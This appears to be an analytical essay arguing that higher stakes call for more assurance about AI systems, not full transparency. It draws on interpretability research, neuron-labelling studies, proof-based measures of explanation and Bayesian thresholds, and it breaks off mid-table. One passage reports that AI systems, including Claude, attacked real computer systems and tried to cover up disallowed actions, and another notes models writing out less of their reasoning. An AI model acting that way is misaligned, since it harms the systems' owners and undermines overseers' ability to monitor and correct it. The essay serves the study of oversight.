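# Whether higher stakes require full transparency of AI systems, or only more of it

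## What transparency means for an AI system, and what the question is

The transparency of an AI system is the degree to which people can obtain and understand the information they need about it. Developers, regulators and researchers often say that the more harm a system could do, the more transparent it must be. Some mean that the required degree of transparency rises with the possible harm. Others mean that above a certain level of possible harm, a system must be completely transparent. These demands are easy to confuse, but a developer who accepted the stricter one might have to shelve systems that the milder one would allow.

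Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from effectively zero in February. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, the company counts Claude as leading a task when it can take the task from a high-level prompt to a finished result while a human mainly reviews and approves. Roughly 30,000 AI agents (running copies of a model that work largely on their own) were doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time. Some of that work goes into Claude's successors.

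On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for the first 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. In the same blog post, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks the developers should stop altogether.

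A waiting period of any length only gives overseers time, and they still have to decide what to find out in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. He had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. One way to do this would be a system of checkpoints. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises it, a model that reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further.

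OpenAI's leaders reason similarly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes limits on development that companies would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, argue that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions. So both companies want overseers to know more about more capable models. The question is how much overseers have to know about a model before they let it help build the next one.

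### Why builders cannot read off what a network has learned

Claude, like the other leading language models, is a neural network: a program that consists of a very large number of simple arithmetical units in layers. A typical unit takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number, its weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and puts the sum through a fixed function $f$:

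$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A language model converts the words of a prompt into numbers, then uses them to compute a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Anyone with a calculator could do any single step of the process.

The difficulty comes from how the network gets its weights. Walmsley (2020) explains in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* that in classical programming, people write the rules and the computer applies them to data, so a reader of the code can in principle work out what the program will do. In machine learning, people supply the data and the computer arrives at rules that fit it. To train a language model, engineers have it predict each next word in an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The engineers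 choose the network's layout and the training procedure, but they don't choose the weights or decide what any weight stands for.

Amazon trained an experimental recruitment tool on many years of past applications and hires, most of them men's. The tool came to mark down CVs that contained words relating to women, although nobody at Amazon had written such a rule. Walmsley notes that in this case people could see fairly easily from the training data what had gone wrong.

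Looking at the weights usually helps much less. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements of the problem from the engineering literature, including Kurd's 2005 description of a network's behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer". MIRI also considers a complete copy of a human brain in a computer. Its owners could search every bit of information in it, but with present knowledge of the brain it would still be close to a black box, a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs.

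Pachocki describes OpenAI's models in much the same terms. People design ordinary software for particular jobs, whereas the models come from a "less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large corpus. He adds that it was not clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at the levels of predictive accuracy where they did. OpenAI's researchers therefore had to test the models to find out what they could do.

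A network's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations, the numbers its units compute while processing an input, change with every input. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are stances such as belief and desire towards something that could be true or false. He locates standing attitudes in the weights and currently active ones in the activations. A person, for example, believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and the belief becomes active when somebody asks. For an overseer, this means that activations bear on what a model is doing now, while weights also hold whatever it might do on some other occasion.

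Many current models also write text as they reason, before giving a final answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is in ordinary language, so an overseer can read it. But it is an output of the network, and nothing in how the network works guarantees that it matches the computation behind it. A model may also write less of it. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a Romanian report from September 2026, cites OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company had not aimed for this.

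Chalmers defines interpretability broadly as explaining what AI systems are doing in terms that a human can understand. Behavioural interpretability uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability uses its internal mechanisms, which in a neural network are the weights and activations. Chalmers distinguishes both from explainability, which is explanation for ordinary users and for the people affected by a system's decisions. A patient who asks why a program diagnosed a particular disease wants an explanation in everyday words, whereas a researcher who asks how a language model represents the world wants a technical one.

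### Transparency of what, to whom and for what purpose

The patient and the researcher need different things, so it makes little sense to call a system transparent without saying to whom and for what purpose. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) treat transparency as a relation among something (X), an audience (A) and a purpose (P). X is transparent to A for P when information about X is available, A can access and understand it, and it is relevant and sufficient for P.

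Their example is a loan applicant who wants to know why a credit-scoring tool turned her down, so that she can contest the decision. Here X is the reason for the decision, A is the applicant or her advocate, and P is contesting it. If the lender sent her every weight in the model, the information would be available and accessible, but she would be no better off. She might need only a short statement that a higher income would have changed the result, though that statement would be of little use to an engineer looking for a fault in the tool.

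Hayes and colleagues also distinguish transparency from openness, which is a willingness to disclose. An open company can still release masses of documents that nobody can use, and a leak can bring some transparency to an organisation that wanted none. Secrecy, an audience's lack of technical training and the complexity of a system can all prevent transparency, and they need different remedies. COMPAS, a program that scores American prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend, is opaque partly because its owner treats the calculations as a trade secret, and the owner could remove that part of the opacity by publishing them. But publishing the calculations of a large neural network would not remove the opacity that comes from its complexity. Walmsley similarly separates "outward" transparency, which concerns relations between a system, its developers, its users and the media, from "functional"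 transparency, which concerns the system's inner workings and which he thinks is in many cases much harder to achieve.

In the Anthropic case, X might be the new model's goals and how it behaves when nobody is reviewing its work, and P is the decision whether to let it do research on its successors. A could be any of several audiences. Anthropic's risk staff see the most. The company has also promised outside "embedded evaluators" access comparable to an employee's, and has named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. The public sees much less, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see. So a model that is fairly transparent to one audience can be almost entirely opaque to another.

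A relation of this kind has a natural limit, because information beyond what the purpose requires adds nothing to it. Hayes and colleagues conclude that X need not be completely transparent to anyone, "merely transparent enough" for the audience to respond to it appropriately. Walmsley also observes that people often neither want nor need to understand a technology completely, provided that it works correctly and nothing of ethical, political or commercial importance depends on the hidden parts. Hayes and colleagues add that their position still counts against using algorithms in high-risk situations if they cannot be made transparent.

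### Stakes, and an old demand

The stakes of trusting a system are how much people lose if it turns out to be unsound, compared with how much they gain if it is sound. If a faulty program would cost a firm £50 million and a sound one would earn it £1 million, the stakes are 50 to 1. If the sound program would earn £100 million instead, the possible loss is the same but the stakes are only 1 to 2. The stakes also depend on what the system is used for, so a method that is harmless for recommending films may carry very high stakes when a court uses it to decide on parole.

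Anthropic gains speed by trusting a sound model. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The loss from trusting an unsound model is harder to quantify, because its faults might carry over into the models it helps build.

People were linking stakes to transparency long before anyone had such a model. In 1977 the philosopher Margaret Boden, in a passage that MIRI quotes, likened AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms and buckets but not enough to stop them flooding the castle. She asked whether programs could be written in ways that would tend to keep humans in control. One of her answers was that programs should be "intelligible and explicit", so that what they are doing isn't buried in the code. She could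 offer this as advice on writing programs because programmers at the time mostly wrote the rules themselves.

By 2009 that had changed. Nusser, whom MIRI also quotes, gave the stakes as the reason for strict transparency requirements on machine learning in safety-related applications. Failure can injure or kill people or damage the environment, and often nobody can correct a wrong decision afterwards. Nusser did not consider high accuracy enough, because even when a neural network does very well on all the data its developers have, they cannot prove that it will do well on every possible combination of inputs. Nusser wanted solutions that experts in the relevant field could validate, but conceded that the methods with the best predictive performance were usually the hardest to interpret.

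MIRI arranged the AI methods of the time along a spectrum from black box to transparent. Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms (which breed candidate solutions by semi-random mutation and recombination) were near the black-box end. Decision trees and systems that state their knowledge in explicit logical sentences were more transparent. MIRI had doubts about this ordering. A logical system with 200 rules may be easy to inspect, but it is much less clear that one with 100,000 rules is, and some systems that are transparent in principle are so complex that they are effectively black boxes. MIRI suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones more transparent. The leading models of 2026 are neural networks, so their overseers can only hope to make opaque methods more transparent.

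### The inference

In the passages that MIRI quotes, neither Boden nor Nusser says how much of a system an inspector has to understand. A reader might infer that because higher stakes need more transparency, the highest stakes need full transparency, meaning transparency with nothing left out. But "nothing left out" can mean several things.

Higher stakes can require more transparency without ever requiring full transparency. A surgeon replacing a heart valve needs to know more about the patient than one removing a mole, but she does not need to know everything. Let $s$ be the stakes, expressed as a ratio, and let $T(s)$ be the degree of transparency they require, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A single number is a crude measure of transparency, which depends on audience and purpose, but it is enough here. The premise that higher stakes require more transparency means only that $T$ rises with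 $s$. The rule $T(s) = s/(s+1)$ satisfies it: stakes of 9 to 1 require 0.9, stakes of 99 to 1 require 0.99, and no finite stakes require 1. A rule under which $T$ keeps rising towards 0.8 without reaching it also satisfies the premise.

Other rules satisfy the premise and do reach 1, for example at stakes of 1,000 to 1. The conclusion may therefore still be true, but it needs further support, such as an argument that at very high stakes anything the overseers have not seen could cause the damage.

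## More transparency and full transparency are different demands

An inspector who requires one system to be more transparent than another needs only a way to compare them. To require full transparency, she also needs to know what the maximum is, and being able to compare things doesn't guarantee that a maximum exists. Whole numbers, for example, can be ranked by size, but there is no largest whole number.

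Transparency is harder to compare than numbers because it varies in several respects at once. Information about a system can differ in scope (how much of the system and its behaviour it covers), depth (how far it explains the system's behaviour rather than just describing it), accuracy and audience. Suppose one developer publishes all of a model's weights, but hardly anyone can make sense of them. Another keeps its weights secret but lets a few outside evaluators study how its model comes to refuse dangerous requests, and they find an explanation that correctly predicts new refusals. The published model is more transparent in scope and audience, while the secret one is more transparent in depth and accuracy.

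Let $a_1, \dots, a_4$ stand for how well system A does in these four respects, and $b_1, \dots, b_4$ for how well system B does. A is more transparent than B without qualification if

$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one } i$$

Neither of the two models passes this test against the other, so the test gives only a partial order, a ranking that can leave two things unranked. Choosing between the models requires deciding what the information is for. A university that wants to run experiments will prefer the published model, but a regulator who wants to know whether refusals will hold up learns more from the secret one.

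Even the mild demand, that transparency should rise with the stakes, has to be stated carefully. A developer could nominally meet it by improving whatever is easiest to improve, for instance by publishing more documents. The added transparency has to be about something that matters to the decision.

Another problem with demanding full transparency is that it is not always clear what would count as full. Accuracy has a clear limit, since a disclosure can contain nothing false. The limit of scope is less clear, because a model has a finite number of weights but, for practical purposes, could meet an endless number of prompts. Depth is even harder to limit, because once somebody has explained what a part of a network does, others can ask why training produced it. A system may also be unable to maximize every aspect of transparency at once, since an accurate account of everything in a large network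 would probably be too long for most audiences to use, and a summary short enough to use would leave things out. Anyone who demands full transparency therefore has to specify what a disclosure must include.

### Four senses of "full"

Four answers are worth separating:

- (a) Full access: the overseers can look at every parameter of the system, meaning every weight and constant in the network.
- (b) Full explanation: they can explain every mechanism by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
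- (c) Full inventory: they have a list of every belief and value that the system has.
- (d) Full assurance: they have no doubt left that could change their decision about the system.

Developers can grant full access today, and often do. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2019, and anyone can download them. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then a researcher at OpenAI, interpreted 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the AI newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts this with biology, where researchers struggle to get any information out of a living cell. Interpretability researchers have perfect information about a network but mostly can't use it yet.

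Full explanation is easiest to imagine for a tiny network, such as one that receives four numbers and returns the largest. Its overseers might describe how it scores each number and copies the largest to the output, which would leave little unexplained. A large language model does arithmetic, translates French and declines to help with poisons, and each of these may involve many mechanisms that share parts. It isn't clear how to count those mechanisms. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the field needs a clearer account of the units of computation in a network. Researchers talk about "circuits", groups of neurons and connections that do a job together, but the essay argues that the usual ways of separating one circuit from another are inconsistent. Without a settled way to separate them, overseers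 could explain a great deal and still not know whether they had explained every mechanism.

Suppose the overseers of an AI agent that buys parts for a factory had a complete list of its beliefs and values. The list might record that the agent believes a supplier is running late and that it wants to stay within budget. No such list could really be complete, since beliefs have no natural last item, but with one the overseers would know that the agent was honest and wanted what the factory wanted. They would still not know that a fault in how it handles large numbers was about to make it order 10,000 pumps when it meant to order 100, because that fault is neither a belief nor a value.

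Full assurance concerns the overseers' decision. Recall the firm that would lose £50 million from a faulty program and gain £1 million from a sound one. If $p$ is the probability that the program is faulty, the firm's expected gain in millions of pounds from running it is

$$(1 - p) \times 1 - p \times 50 = 1 - 51p$$

which is positive as long as $p$ is below 1/51, or about 2%. If one engineer puts $p$ at 0.5% and another at 1%, they disagree, and neither is certain that the program is sound, but their doubts make no difference to whether the firm should run it. If their estimates ran from 1% to 4%, the doubts would matter and the firm would have reason to look further. The engineers might have reached their estimates by testing alone, without explaining a single mechanism.

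A stricter reader could object that any doubt could change the decision, because the firm would certainly change its mind if it learned that the program was faulty. On that reading, full assurance means certainty, which nobody has about any technology. In a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that people can make AI's risks very small but never precisely zero. On the weaker and more useful reading, full assurance means that the remaining doubt is too small, given the stakes, to make refusal the better choice.

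A disclosure can give overseers full assurance in this weaker sense even if it is partial in every other sense. Here, a disclosure is "sufficient" if what it leaves out would not change the decision it is meant to inform. The engineers' test results would be sufficient for the firm.

### Which sense the stakes call for

Suppose the possible loss rises from £50 million to £500 million. The firm should now run the program only if the chance of a fault is below 1/501, or about 0.2%, so estimates of 0.5% and 1% are no longer good enough. The engineers have to find out more, but the larger loss gives them no reason to prefer any particular method. They could run more tests, read more of the code or explain more of the mechanism, and the firm should prefer whichever brings the estimate down most reliably.

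This suggests that higher stakes are a reason to seek access, explanation or inventory only insofar as these help assure the engineers that the program is sound. If the engineers already have that assurance, explaining one more mechanism doesn't reduce the firm's expected loss. If they have every parameter, or even every belief and value, but are still unsure, the stakes give the firm as much reason to hold back as before.

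One objection is that people want explanations for reasons other than avoiding loss, and some of those reasons grow stronger as more is at stake for them. A prisoner whose parole depends on a score has a stronger claim to know the reason for it than a viewer has to know why a service recommended a film. But like the rejected loan applicant, the prisoner needs only the reason for one decision, which is far less than full explanation.

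Understanding a system can also lower the stakes by reducing the loss from a failure. Engineers who know why a program failed can repair it sooner, so they may be right to want more explanation than they need to decide whether to run it. The firm can count this benefit when it estimates its possible losses. Access, however, can raise the stakes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. Giving everyone full access to a dangerous model would include the people those clusters are meant to keep out.

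The most important objection is that at very high stakes only full explanation may give assurance, because whatever the overseers have not explained could be the part that causes harm. If so, the highest stakes do require full explanation, though as a means to assurance. Anyone who argues this way has to show that nothing less demanding would provide that assurance. It also matters a good deal whether full explanation is possible at all.

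### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability first aimed for something close to full explanation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, they hoped to match neurons to concepts one by one, for example by finding a neuron that fires only when the model is processing something about cats. They soon found that many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

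If neurons 1 and 2 firing together stand for a cat, and neurons 1 and 3 for a chair, then neuron 1 has no clear meaning on its own. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to represent a model's activations with a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. In 2023 this worked well on an artificially simple model with 512 neurons. On real language models, different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and features with clear labels turned out to be vague. For example, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. Astral Codex Ten adds that in practical uses such as lie detection, these feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

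Many in the field were still hopeful in early 2025. In April, Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people should not deploy very powerful systems while ignorant of how they work. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. This goal is demanding but closer to assurance than to full explanation, just as a doctor can detect most diseases without understanding everything that goes on in a body.

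By the end of 2026, two of the best-known teams had moved away from seeking full explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its members now work on problems that stand directly in the way of advanced AI going well, choose those where their skills give them an advantage, and judge their progress by empirical feedback. A researcher taking this approach who wants to know whether a model is lying will use a crude probe if it works, without insisting on understanding the mechanism of lying first.

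Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term agenda of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that overseers may soon learn less from models' written reasoning, so they need tools that read activations directly. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and people need to find out why. The team has also begun research that describes what models do at levels of abstraction other than individual mechanisms.

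These researchers worked in the field and had believed in it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out what the field had yet to solve, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere. They included Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, who later put their names to the Google DeepMind post, and Jack Lindsey, who wrote Anthropic's update.

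The two announcements show that people with excellent access to frontier models don't expect full explanation in time for the decisions they face over the next year or so. They don't show that full explanation is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. The models are already misbehaving and his team could help now, which would be a reason to put that work first even if full explanation were achievable.

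Some researchers doubt that full transparency is possible. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said in October 2024 that he didn't think people would ever interpret what happens inside them, for fundamental reasons, although they might get some interesting clues. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*, which quotes him, adds that he hoped instead to break down the process by which an AI reaches its answers into parts that people can interpret. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Both remarks are opinions, and both predate the most striking evidence against them.

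### What Cammarata found in the neurons

That evidence appeared on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata wrote for the interpretability company Goodfire and labels a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, a theory he helped put forward.

His most famous case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata looked for a single feature shared by the images that activate it and concluded that the neuron detects V-shapes. If he is right, it should also respond to pointed things unrelated to cats or cars. According to Hindustan Times, it fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural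 Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that rounded shapes lower the neuron's activation.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had looked even worse, with almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata says the network's design overloaded its later layers, and weak tools made the result look more chaotic than it was. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to make them learn better. He reports that with these changes, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

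Cammarata explains most of what still looks like polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and picks up related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. For hard cases, he advises describing the neuron without listing groups of nouns.

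For large language models, he counts "poles" rather than neurons. Each neuron has two poles, because its activation can be positive or negative and each sign may have its own job. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4%. He also went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

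A headline comparing the 1.7% of 2023 with the 90% of 2026 would be misleading, as thezvi points out, because the figures come from different models and count different things. Even on GPT-2 XL, the old figure is the share of neurons he managed to interpret, while the new one is the share with one main meaning. The new figure also has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way from sample size alone. The change on GPT-2 XL is still very large, given that the model's weights have stayed the same.

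Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. This is a serious worry, because an ingenious observer can find something in common between almost any items. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, and suggests that it might be detecting things that come from Italy. That label is unproven until someone tests the neuron on other Italian things and on similar things from Spain. The V-shape neuron has passed a test of this kind, but the 90% estimate depends on how many of the other labels would pass one too.

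In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper claims that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time, and that short descriptions of them are enough to predict how they fire. It compares neurons with random directions in a model's activations to check that real neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) adds some support, finding that researchers can trace a model's circuits about as sparsely using neurons as using features from sparse autoencoders.

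To test sparsity, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly activated neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), set the rest to zero, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, about 7.8%, raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an unreviewed, pseudonymous post, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. So as models grow, each neuron may become easier to label while the full account of a single predicted token gets longer.

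### From neurons to a whole system

Even if the 90% figure is right and researchers soon raise it to 100%, they would still be some way from explaining every mechanism. Similarly, someone who knows what every word in a contract means may not notice that two clauses forty pages apart together let the other party withdraw.

Nanda makes this point with an example in Hindustan Times. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Even GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has

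$$\frac{307{,}200 \times 307{,}199}{2} \approx 47 \text{ billion}$$

pairs of neurons, and a mechanism may involve dozens of neurons. Most of these pairs presumably do nothing interesting together, but researchers have to find the ones that do. Neurons are also only some of a language model's parts. Others, called attention heads, move information from one place in the text to another, and an audit of neurons doesn't explain them.

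The labels are also only as good as the texts researchers tested them on. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes, which a smaller collection of texts might never have revealed. In another pseudonymous LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people wanted mechanistic interpretability because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in unfamiliar situations. If the discarded activations are the ones that matter in those situations, an average error increase of only 2.9% over ordinary text is not very reassuring.

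Cammarata answers some of this with the best reply that defenders of the ambitious programme have made to the pragmatists. He thinks understanding compounds. As in a jigsaw puzzle, every neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. In his view, researchers who look for "deception" directly will probably miss the smaller mechanisms that make it up. AI agents could do much of the labour. In a post reproduced in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, he predicts that researchers will complete the ambitious programme before it is most needed, perhaps soon.

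He may be right, but this part of his argument has the least support, and he calls the claim that neurons might be most of what people need highly speculative. Checking a label for one neuron is much easier than checking an explanation of how a thousand of them produce a decision. He also works for an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. thezvi considers the essay an important update on how networks form and operate, but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. That seems about right. Full explanation of a large model looks less remote than it did in 2025, but nobody has achieved it for any leading model, and there is no good argument yet that it is possible or that it is impossible.

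### A case where understanding has a measure

The percentage of neurons that have been labelled is a poor measure of how well anyone understands a network, because it leaves out how the neurons work together. Gross and colleagues tried a better measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), asking how much an explanation of a network helps someone prove that the network works.

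They trained small networks to return the largest of several numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63. One way to prove how often the network is right is to run it on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs and count the correct answers. The result is exact, but the proof is long and requires no understanding of the network.

Suppose researchers believe the network gives larger numbers higher scores and copies the number with the highest score to the output. In a simplified version of the task, they could check that each number scores higher than the one below it, which takes 63 comparisons, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. That makes 127 checks instead of 16.8 million. They would also have to allow for everything in the weights that their explanation ignores, so a short proof usually guarantees less than the true accuracy. For example,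 it might show only that a network that is right 99.9% of the time is right at least 95% of the time.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which discusses the method as a way to judge explanations of any mechanism, describes it in general terms. Researchers write a program $V(\theta, E)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $E$ the explanation. The program returns a number that the network's accuracy provably can't fall below:

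$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{accuracy of the network}$$

A better explanation brings the guarantee closer to the true accuracy, shortens the proof, or does both. If an explanation is wrong about the network, the proof has to allow for a large error, so the guarantee will be weak. Gross and colleagues could therefore use the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation was.

This gives "more understanding" a definite meaning, though once again it is a partial order, since one explanation may allow a shorter proof while another gives a stronger guarantee. The method also shows that complete assurance is possible without explanation, because running the toy network on every input establishes its accuracy without showing how it works. A language model has far too many possible prompts for a computer to run them all, so a proof about the model would have to rely on explanation.

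Researchers haven't got that far. Gross and colleagues worked with single-layer networks that lacked the ordinary neurons Cammarata studies, and they couldn't shorten one part of the proof much. Their main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. Suppose neighbouring scores differ by at least 5 units and an explanation ignores 20 small effects, each of which could shift the difference by up to 0.3. Most of these effects would cancel out, and their total would typically be between 1 and 2. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the same way and add up to 6, so it fails even though the network works. A large network has an enormous number of such effects. Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases, which would be easier to get but would give less assurance about the rare case that an overseer of a high-stakes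 system worries about.

### If nobody can meet the demand

According to a philosophical principle usually traced to Kant, "ought" implies "can", so a lifeguard who can't reach a swimmer in time has no duty to save him. One might similarly argue that if no developer can explain every mechanism in a large model, no developer has a duty to, and people should stop demanding it.

The principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible doesn't free developers from a demand for full explanation. A driver who can't see through thick fog has no duty to see through it, but she does have a duty not to drive. Likewise, the demand is that a developer either explain every mechanism or not deploy the model, and developers can always choose not to deploy. As long as nobody can supply a full explanation, the demand is therefore a ban on deployment.

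For most systems such a ban would be absurd. Nobody has fully explained the language models that people use to draft letters, but the harm they could do in that role doesn't justify withdrawing them. For some systems, though, a ban may be the right result, and a rule isn't flawed just because it sometimes forbids things. Mathur reports that even Amodei, whose company would be subject to it, has proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if they judged the risks unacceptable. If a model could do irreversible damage on a very large scale and its overseers had no good evidence that it was sound, they should keep it switched off, even if that seemed unfair to a developer who had done everything possible to inspect it.

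But then the overseers are banning the model because they lack assurance. If they ban it for lack of full explanation, they will treat a developer who has explained 95% of the mechanisms and passed every test exactly like one who has explained nothing, and neither will gain much from explaining a little more. They also won't know how long the ban will last, since it may be a few years if Cammarata is right but will be forever if Bengio is. A regulator who requires assurance instead can be just as strict, refusing every model while the doubts are too large, and she can also tell developers what those doubts are and what evidence would remove them.

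## How much more evidence higher stakes call for

A regulator who requires assurance has to decide how much of it to require. Suppose that deploying a system brings a gain of $B$ if the system is sound and a loss of $L$ if it is unsound, and that refusing it brings neither. If $p$ is the probability that the system is unsound, deploying is better on average than refusing when

$$(1-p)B - pL > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{B}{L}$$

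The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that the system is unsound. For the firm that stands to gain £1 million or lose £50 million, these odds must be below 1 to 50. If the stakes are $s = L/B$, the probability that the system is sound must exceed $s/(s+1)$. This is the earlier example of a requirement that rises with the stakes but never reaches 1.

Weatherson (2024), in *Interests*, a chapter on how knowledge relates to action, uses the same inequality and points out that a small gain raises the requirement just as a large loss does. *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism* gives the example of a man walking to a shop who could check its location on his phone. If he doesn't check and is right, he gains a few seconds of undistracted strolling. If he is wrong, he has to wander a few blocks, which is about twenty times as bad as the stroll is good. He should therefore skip the check only if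 the odds that he is right are at least about 20 to 1. He is at most 95% sure of the location, which makes the odds at most 19 to 1, so he should check. The requirement is high even though he has little to lose, because he gains so little by not checking.

### From stakes to evidence

Overseers rarely start with no opinion about a system. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it is unsound, perhaps because about one in ten similar systems turned out to have a serious fault. The odds that it is unsound are then 1 to 9. They inspect it and get a result that is $R$ times more probable if the system is sound than if it is unsound. This number is the likelihood ratio of the result, and by Bayes' theorem the overseers should divide the odds of unsoundness by it. They can deploy the system if

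$$\frac{1}{9R} < \frac{B}{L}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad R > \frac{L}{9B}$$

Suppose an inspection passes 90% of sound systems and 5% of unsound ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. If further inspections are equally good and independent, meaning that earlier results don't change the chance that a sound system passes or the chance that an unsound one does, the ratios multiply. Two passes give 324, three give 5,832, four give 104,976 and five give nearly 1.9 million.

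| Stakes ($L/B$) | Likelihood ratio required | In bits | Passes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 3.5 | 1 |
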